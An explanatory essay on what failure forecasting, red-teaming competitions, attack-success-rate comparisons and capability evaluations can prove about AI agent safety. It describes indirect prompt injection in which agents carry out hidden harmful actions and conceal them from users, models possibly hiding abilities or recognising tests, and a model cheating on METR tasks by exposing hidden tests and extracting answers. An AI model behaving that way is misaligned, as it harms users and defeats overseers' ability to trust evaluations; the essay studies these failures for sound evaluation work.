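A different approach is to measure how close each test came to failure and extrapolate from those measurements. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Because the same query can produce different answers, one with a probability of 2% will usually look harmless if the evaluator samples it once, but that probability provides information that a count of failures would miss.

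The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores from the evaluation. It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Suppose the line puts the worst query in 100 at a score of −1.5 and the worst in 1,000 at −1.2. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.3, so the worst in 100,000 should score −0.6. These three scores convert back to elicitation probabilities of about 1%, 4% and 16%.

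Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been far off. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what an agent does with real tools.

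The method adds two assumptions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states both. The highest scores must continue along a straight line up to the scale of the deployment, and the evaluation set must contain the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in deployment. Drawing evaluation and deployment inputs from the same distribution does not guarantee the second assumption. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred.

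Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast underestimated the highest risk. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They propose training the model itself until its worst cases become predictable. In two artificial test settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

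In a more favourable check, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) randomly split 7,725 queries into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and the evaluation set reliably predicted the worst risks in the deployment set. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The check therefore satisfied the assumption that failed on the toxic prompts.

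Another reason for caution is that the shape of a tail is hard to estimate from few data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated how heavy the tail of toxic outputs was for a model with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts the two estimates differed by 0.28, and a standard test detected no problem with the fit. With 30,000 prompts they differed by 0.009. The straight-line forecast estimates something different, but it also depends on a small number of extreme values. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes checking such extrapolations as extremely difficult in practice, because the data needed to check them are unavailable.

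Extrapolation can fail completely, as it does for the repaired refund agent. When the agent starts with empty memory, its violation rate is exactly zero, so no number of near misses in those runs could be used to predict the 21% rate that occurs when an old approval is in memory.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running in parallel would need 34 years.

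Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing cannot establish such rates for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that the required tests would take too long. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that if a program has run for a time t without failing, a person with no useful prior information should give it only about an even chance of running for another t without failing.

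If every violation rate seemed equally likely before testing, then after n runs without a violation, the probability that the next k runs are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 520 clean runs, there is about a 50% chance that the next 520 are all clean. For an agent that does 100,000 runs a day, the chance that the next day is clean is about 0.5%. Someone with good grounds for expecting a very low violation rate can justify a higher probability, but then most of the confidence comes from those grounds and little from the tests.

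Agents are easier to test in bulk than aircraft, because thousands of copies can run at once. A service with 100,000 runs a day would reach three million in a month, enough to support a violation rate of at most one in a million if no run had a violation. However, any violations would affect real customers. The count also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Bhardwaj describes an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has changed the underlying model without notice.

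Combining safeguards does not reduce the number of test runs needed to confirm a very low failure rate directly. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs, and a separate monitor misses one violation in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one unnoticed violation in a million runs. Butler and Finelli examined the equivalent proposal for flight software, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the results. In both cases, the multiplication is valid only if failures are independent, and confirming that directly means observing how often they occur together. For the agent and its monitor, this would take about three million runs.

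## What red-teaming establishes

A tester who suspects that the refund agent keeps old approvals can test for that fault directly. She logs in, gets an approval, logs out, logs in again and issues a refund, and the fault appears on her first attempt. Her success rate is 100%, although only one in 1,024 random runs breaks the rule.

Red-teamers pick the cases they expect to fail, so their success rate depends on their skill and choice of targets as well as on the agent. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot exercise for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which members of the public tried to draw as many violations as possible from three language models. A participant who found one request that worked and sent fifty variations of it would have added fifty violations to the count, but ordinary users would not have met violations any more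 often.

### What a reproduced failure proves

A single successful attack proves that this version of the model, with these instructions, tools, permissions and saved memory, can break the rule in at least one run. If the shop changes the model or rewrites the instructions, the proof does not cover the new configuration, though the same attack is an obvious one to try first.

The proof also requires that the violation actually happened. An agent may write that it has sent the money without sending it, and some tests count an unsafe request or a stated intention as a violation. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases built to avoid these errors. Each has a target violation, an initial state, and a verifier, which is a program that inspects the recorded tool calls and the final state of the environment. A language model writes the steps that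 set up the initial state. The testing software saves those steps as a script and replays them unchanged, so a second laboratory starts from the same emails, files and pending payments as the first.

Feng and colleagues published 1,600 of these cases. On four agent products, the average attack success rate reached 93.9% when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the tools' results. Because the cases are designed to cause violations, this figure does not measure how often the products misbehave in ordinary use. Each verified violation does prove that the product tested can fail in that way.

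An agent can still behave differently when it is run again from the same initial state. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition to attack AI agents, then repeated a selection of the successful attacks on the models they had first worked on. Many of the repeats failed, and even for the most resistant model families the repeat success rate was only somewhere above 50%. An attack that works only half the time still proves that a successful attack exists.

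Reproducing a finding mainly helps rule out false alarms. Suppose a procedure reports a harm with probability ε when the model cannot produce it. According to Kaur, a reproduced finding then multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harm by 1/ε, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a factor of 100.

### When a failed search is evidence of safety

Suppose instead that a red team finds nothing in two weeks. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the team was to find a problem if there was one. Kaur defines two detection rates for a campaign. The campaign produces a harm with probability q₁ if the model is unsafe, and with probability q₀ if the model's risk is acceptable. An acceptable model need not be perfect, so q₀ can be well above zero.

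A failed campaign has probability 1 − q₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. It therefore multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds:

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

| q₁ | q₀ | An unsafe model survives | An acceptable model survives | Evidence from one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
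| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% of the time | 90% | 3.17 bits: odds fall ninefold |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 10% | 15% | 0.58 bits: odds fall by a third |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | None |
| 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.1% | 15% | 7.23 bits: odds fall 150-fold |

The first three pairs are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real red team. If a team breaks unsafe models with probability 0.9 and acceptable ones with probability 0.1, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. If a second team breaks unsafe models just as often but acceptable ones with probability 0.85, a model that survives does so mostly by luck. Five independent failed campaigns by this team provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one by the first. A published attack success rate cannot distinguish the two teams, because at best it measures q₁, which is 0.9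 for both.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances of survival. Kaur writes that it depends on the gap between the two rates, which is not quite right. In the last row the gap is only 0.149, against 0.8 in the first, yet the evidence is more than twice as strong. A team that breaks nearly every model can therefore still provide strong evidence if unsafe models almost never get past it. Such a low miss rate is hard to show. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the team misses at most one unsafe model in a thousand takes about 3,000 campaigns without a miss.

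To measure q₁, the team needs a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour or capability in question. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. A short trial also leaves q₁ uncertain. If all ten campaigns against the control succeed, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 0.74. With q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the new model would then provide at least 1.8 bits of evidence, rather than 3.17.

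Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that somebody has independent grounds to call acceptable. If nobody can estimate q₀, an upper bound on it still gives a lower bound on the strength of the evidence. A control can also be misleading. If the new model recognises that it is being tested and the control does not, the measured q₁ will be too high.

It is easy to overcount red-teaming campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one in light of the last reply, has run one trial, because the probes depend on one another. Counting them as a hundred trials at 0.9 against 0.1 would give 317 bits of evidence, enough to divide the odds by a 96-digit number. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Even then, two experts who learned from the same papers may miss the same weaknesses, so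 the second failed search can provide less evidence than the first.

### Two public competitions

The largest published counts come from competitions hosted online by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers. Participants attacked language models that acted as agents with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent managed the medical records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's record.

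Dziemian and colleagues' later competition, also supported by UK AISI, focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while working for someone else. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and revealed nothing about it in its final reply to the user.

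| | 2025 competition | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested as agents | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the 2025 competition, every model failed on every target behaviour, which proves that each of these failures is possible. But if thousands of people given a month can break any model, safe or unsafe, then Kaur's q₁ and q₀ are both close to one, and a successful attack does little to show whether a model is safe.

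In the later competition, some searches for a successful attack did fail. The published rates cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out four from a preliminary round. Attackers had their highest success rate, 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed in all 37 scenarios. They had their lowest, 0.5%, against Claude Opus 4.5. They found a successful attack on Opus in 13 scenarios, each an existence proof, and their searches failed in the other 24.

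Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. The rule of three does not apply to them because they were neither random nor independent. The Gemini results are closer to a positive control. The same crowd won all 37 scenarios against that weaker model, so none of the 24 was impossible by design. This does not establish how often the crowd would find a weakness in a model as resistant as Opus.

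The 464 participants were also far from equal and independent searchers. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and that readers should not treat the success rates as measures of security in real use.

They also call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because the attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. The attackers' knowledge supports this, but the rates average over beginners and early failures, and a skilled attacker can do much better. When the organisers tried 2,679 previously successful attacks on every model, the success rate was 45% against Gemini, up from 8.5%, and 2.5% against Opus, up from 0.5%. Some of these attacks had first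 succeeded against the same model, which raises the figures, but a real attacker can also reuse whatever worked before.

The same repeats show that a test set's results depend on which model its attacks were collected from. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A benchmark made from them would have given Opus a perfect score, even though people had already beaten it in 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks collected from Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues note that defences that stopped every attack in a fixed set have later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

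Gray Swan now runs the competition repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from the last quarter of 2025 to August 2026, and a three-week contest with prizes for attacking the agent software that companies actually ship. This contest removes one weakness of the earlier evidence, which is that a successful attack on a simulated shop proves nothing about the real shop's tools and permissions.

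### Comparing attack success rates

Since nearly every model fails eventually, developers compare attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when such a comparison is meaningful. They give two conditions that together are sufficient. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity requires each rate to measure its quantity well.

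Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure is a comparison of two methods of attacking the same model. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 replies and counted as successful if at least one was harmful, whereas the older method got a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. The reported difference is therefore weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

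The effect of repeating a request is large enough to hide whether an attack method does anything. On an older Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model. The two studies used different automatic judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a method works should first show that it beats plain repetition.

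Judges cause trouble with the second condition. An automatic judge has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes it recognises, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. If the true success rate is α, the rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and a judge classifies 80% of replies correctly on both. The judge reports success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second because it makes different errors on each. On the first, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies. On the second, it detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies. A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

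False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a judge that flags 90% of successes and just 1% of harmless replies would give a measured rate of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Dziemian and colleagues' competition was better protected than most against this error, because in 39 of its 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the target action.

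The list of requests can also make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety.

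*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall success rate of 12.7% per user session, and a session can contain many attempts. Its rate per attempt is 3.4%, close to the later competition's overall rate of 3.2%, which is also per attempt. The difference between 12.7% and 3.2% therefore does not show that agents became much safer within a year. Nor are the similar per-attempt rates evidence that agents stayed equally safe, because the models, scenarios, participants and definitions of success all changed between the competitions.

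Comparisons within one competition are more reliable, though the ordering of the models deserves more trust than the size of the gaps between them. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced attacks from between 130 and 160 people. The broad ordering also held when the organisers repeated the collected attacks. However, three models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which the agent operates a computer screen. Gemini did worst in those scenarios, where 16.2% of attacks on it succeeded. Without them it would still have come last, but by much less.

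### What fixed test sets leave out

Many developers rely on a published list of test scenarios instead of holding competitions. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited three such lists with SafeAudit, a tool that looks for unsafe situations a list does not cover.

SafeAudit first gives a language model descriptions of an agent's tools. The model generates sequences of tool calls that a real request might trigger, along with ways each could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching people and the agent might silently pick one. The agent might send a payment to an account number that was correct three steps earlier but no longer is, or it might never check that an action took effect. The model then turns these patterns into concrete test cases, varying who the user is and how much they leave to the agent's judgement. The main experiment used 500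 cases, 20 for each of 25 groups of patterns.

To decide which generated cases were new, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a rule for each case in the existing test set, stating what the agent must or must not do to avoid that failure. They reduced these rules to a small set that still prevented all the failures in the test set, then added them to the agent's instructions one at a time. A generated case counts as new if the agent still handles it unsafely once all the rules have been added. They used this method because similar wording is a poor guide, since two similar requests can expose different faults.

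The headline result is that more than 20% of the unsafe patterns remained uncovered, but the share varied widely by agent and environment. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% across 12 simulated environments. In the four environments from AgentHarm, a test set about harmful uses of tools, it stayed below 20% for all three agents in the main comparison. With the stronger GPT-5, it was between 6.6% and 13.4% in five environments from another test set.

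These percentages are shares of the cases that SafeAudit generated, not of all the unsafe situations an agent could meet, which nobody can count. They also depend on the agent as well as the test set, because a case can remain unsafe either when no rule addresses it or when the agent ignores a rule that does. In the email environment, the uncovered share was 9.8% with GPT-5 and 45% with Qwen3-32B on the same benchmark, so much of the difference must come from the agents. SafeAudit drops a case the first time the agent handles it safely, so it probably undercounts failures that happen only some of the time.

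The individual failures are more convincing than the percentages. In one, a user wanted the agent to deal with an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one. Each action looked normal by itself, and no case in the existing test set had this pattern.

Chen and colleagues describe SafeAudit as systematic enumeration, but it has no point at which it has covered everything, as the model checker's breadth-first search of the refund model does. Any failure that the language model does not generate is missing from the list. The uncovered share levels off as the number of cases grows, but a percentage will do that in any large sample from a single source, even if that source leaves much out. Chen and colleagues say that the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded and that they do not claim completeness.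 They also do not explicitly assume malicious users, so the kind of attack that people tried in the two competitions is largely outside the audit.

### The dispute over red-teaming's worth

Critics have argued that red-teaming often reassures people without making anything safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and surveyed the research literature. They concluded that using red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". They found no agreement on what a red team should look for, who should be on it or what it should publish. Only three of the six exercises resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour found.

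Their most damaging finding is that testers with limited time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone completely untested. Prizes can make this worse or better. The 2025 competition rewarded participants for their total number of successes, which favours easy targets, but it also paid for being the first to break something, which encourages people to try the hard ones.

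Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. They want red teams to question a project from conception to retirement, including its data, its interfaces and the organisation's incentives. The refund agent supports their argument, because conversations with the language model alone would not reveal that the approval service keeps cancelled approvals alive for ten minutes, or that two copies of the agent share one approval record. Majumdar et al. add that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless somebody tracks each finding, repairs the fault and checks the repair.

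Red-teaming can find faults that no specification had named. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize success rates but accept that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof" and reveal "unknown unknowns" without measuring anything. A formal proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down, and a benchmark covers only the cases that someone thought of. A person who is free to explore can recognize a bad outcome that nobody had thought to forbid.

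This reply is strong, but it applies better to open-ended exploration than to the large competitions. In both competitions, the organisers chose the harmful outcomes beforehand, and participants looked for new ways to bring them about. Their thousands of successes reveal a great deal about how agents fail, but much less about kinds of harm that nobody had considered. The critics are right that, without q₁ and q₀, a reader cannot tell whether a report of only "our red team found nothing" carries three bits of evidence or none. Their argument does not weaken the evidence from a failure that a team has found and reproduced.

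The value of that failure depends on what the developer does with it. The tester's five actions on the refund agent show that logging out must cancel the approval, a rule the shop had never written. Once the shop writes the rule, a model checker can test it against every sequence of actions in the model. If the programmers just repeat her attack after the repair, they learn only that this one sequence no longer works.

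## What capability evaluations establish

Capability evaluations test what a model could do if someone tried to get the most out of it, whereas red-teamers look for situations in which an agent breaks a rule. Testers give the model a task, tools and help, and check whether it succeeds. Developers and governments want to know what a model could do because one that can't break into a company's network needs fewer safeguards than one that can.

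A single success proves that the model can do the task with the tools and computing it was given. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the elicitation used, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a capability. A model is under-elicited if it could have done better under other conditions.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that observed behaviour alone can establish that a model has a capability. They deny that it can show that a model's catastrophic capabilities are bounded, since a model that hid an ability during testing would leave the same record as one that never had it. That is right about any single record, but some failures to show an ability are still better evidence than others that the model lacks it. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider behavioural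 tests often adequate for narrow capability bounds where the stakes are moderate. As with a red team's failed search, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it, which testers can partly measure.

### How much the test conditions matter

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores depend on test conditions. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked on five benchmarks. They had far more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than benchmarks usually allow, automatic summaries of their earlier work so they could continue, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The models received feedback on whether each answer was right in half of the attempts, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other half.

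The effect of a larger token budget varied greatly between benchmarks. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, added 11.9 percentage points on average. Going from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath added 11.7 points, although this result is based on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. A low score can therefore be due mostly to a small budget, and testers find out whether it is by trying a larger one.

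Extra chances to answer also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best submission scored 9.3 points higher than the first without feedback and 25.2 points higher with it. Best-submission scores credit a model if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. So a claim that a model can answer a question may mean that it can do so if someone tells it when to stop. That assumption is fair for an intruder on a network, who usually sees whether a step has worked, but poor for a patient with a medical question.

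Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate their capability more than that of older models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives an example. The UK institute has six self-contained hacking tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. The token limit had caused the earlier failures on that task, which the capped score alone would not have shown.

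### Three completions in ten

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that an attacker, starting from inside, takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a later checkpoint, a version from later in the model's development, succeeded in 6 of 10. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

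The intervals in this table come from the Clopper-Pearson method, in its two-sided 95% form.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
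| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The existence claim, that both checkpoints can finish the range, needs no interval.

The claim that a persistent attacker would succeed also holds. At a completion rate of 30%, nine attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. At the bottom of the interval, it takes 44 attempts to reach 95%. That costs more, but an attacker with enough money could still do it, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts.

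The results do not establish that the model usually fails, because the interval for the earlier checkpoint's completion rate extends well above one half. The completions alone also do not show that the later checkpoint is better at this range, since two versions with the same true rate would differ by at least this much in about 37% of such comparisons. Mythos Preview's three completions against none for Opus 4.6 could easily be chance too. Its average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence that it is stronger.

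All ten attempts also used the same network, so they provide almost no evidence of how Mythos Preview would perform on a different company's network. AISI points out that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

The difference between 30% and 60% matters less for a capability that people fear than for the refund agent, because an attacker can discard failed attempts but a shop needs every refund to be right. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. On The Last Ones, the earlier checkpoint scores 0.16 and the later one scores 0.04, so the later checkpoint is less consistent, although it is more worrying because it succeeds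 more often.

### Turning a failure into an upper bound

Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, imitates a network that controls industrial equipment. In April, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier checkpoint could have done so, but it does show that the April failure was not a limit on every checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

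The May result also changed what later failures on Cooling Tower can show. Until then, nobody knew whether any model could finish it with AISI's tools and budget, so the setup might have been to blame for a failure. The newer checkpoint now serves as a positive control. Suppose another model fails ten times in a row. If the control's true success rate is 30%, an equally good model would do this only 2.8% of the time, so the odds that the new model is as good as the control, rather than one that never finishes, fall by a factor of about 35. If the control's true rate is 7%, the bottom of its interval, an equally good model would fail all ten attempts about half the time, and the odds only halve. Repeating the control to narrow that interval is worth the effort, because it reduces the risk of misreading every later failure.

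A control has to need the same kind of help as the model under test. If the new model works badly with AISI's software for some trivial reason, such as a different format for tool calls, the control will not reveal it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a routine precaution in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try each model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose the agent software and fix spurious failures. They then run the model on the separate tasks used for scoring, and check afterwards whether it had enough tokens.

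Testers can also fine-tune the model on examples of the task, so that the result depends less on finding the right prompt. Failure after competent training on similar tasks is much better evidence of a limit than failure after a few prompts, even if the model was deliberately underperforming before the training. How much training is appropriate depends on whom the bound is supposed to cover. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. If the weights are secret and the developer controls all training, outsiders have fewer options, and prompting by skilled people may be the right standard as long as nobody steals the weights.

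Even so, someone may later find a better method, so a cautious tester leaves a margin between the task that the model fails and the task that would cause harm. AISI's ranges provide some of this margin because they have no defenders, and a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to manage a defended one. A success on these ranges is less alarming for the same reason, since it doesn't show that the model could overcome defenders. In general, testers can set upper bounds with tasks easier than the real one and prove a capability with harder ones.

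The margin by which a model falls short of a capability threshold shrinks as newer models are released. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, if a model falls short by a factor of eight in task length, its successors would close the gap in a little over a year. An upper bound therefore needs a date and a named model version. AISI's experience with two checkpoints suggests that the version matters even when the model's name stays the same.

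### Time horizons

METR measures capability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is not how long the model itself works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The current version uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the majority, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relied on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

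p/(1 − p) = (H/t)^β,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are even. Take an invented model with a horizon of four hours and β = 1. On one-hour tasks its odds are 4 to 1, which is 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon, where the odds are 99 to 1, is under two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

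A 50% chance of success on the curve can also average over tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, an attacker could get nearly all of them done by trying six times, but six tries were not enough for around a third of these tasks.

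The measure seems fairly stable within the range of its tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and the new horizons generally fell inside the old confidence intervals. The measure becomes less stable when a model succeeds on nearly every task. With β = 1 again, a model that completes 90% of 16-hour tasks has an estimated horizon of 9 × 16 = 144 hours, while one that completes 95% has an estimated horizon of 19 × 16 = 304 hours. If the test had five tasks of that length and six runs of each, a difference of one or two runs out of thirty would separate those estimates.

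The best models are now roughly at the limit of what these tests can measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in March that there are few very long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guesses (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. "At least 16 hours" is a sensible way to report such a result, because a test that a model nearly always passes can give a lower bound on its ability but not an upper bound. Without the token limit, success rates on AISI's hacking tasks are also so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon at all. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant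 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

Even a precise horizon would describe only tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, have a clear criterion that a program can check, and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

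### When the agent cheats

A success proves that an agent has a capability only if the agent completed the task legitimately. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its deployment and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some submissions, the model included code that exposed a hidden set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

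METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Counting a cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, the ones that could have distinguished a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

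The cheating is conclusive evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that tests it. For someone deciding how securely to contain an agent, that evidence may be more useful than a good estimate of the agent's time horizon.

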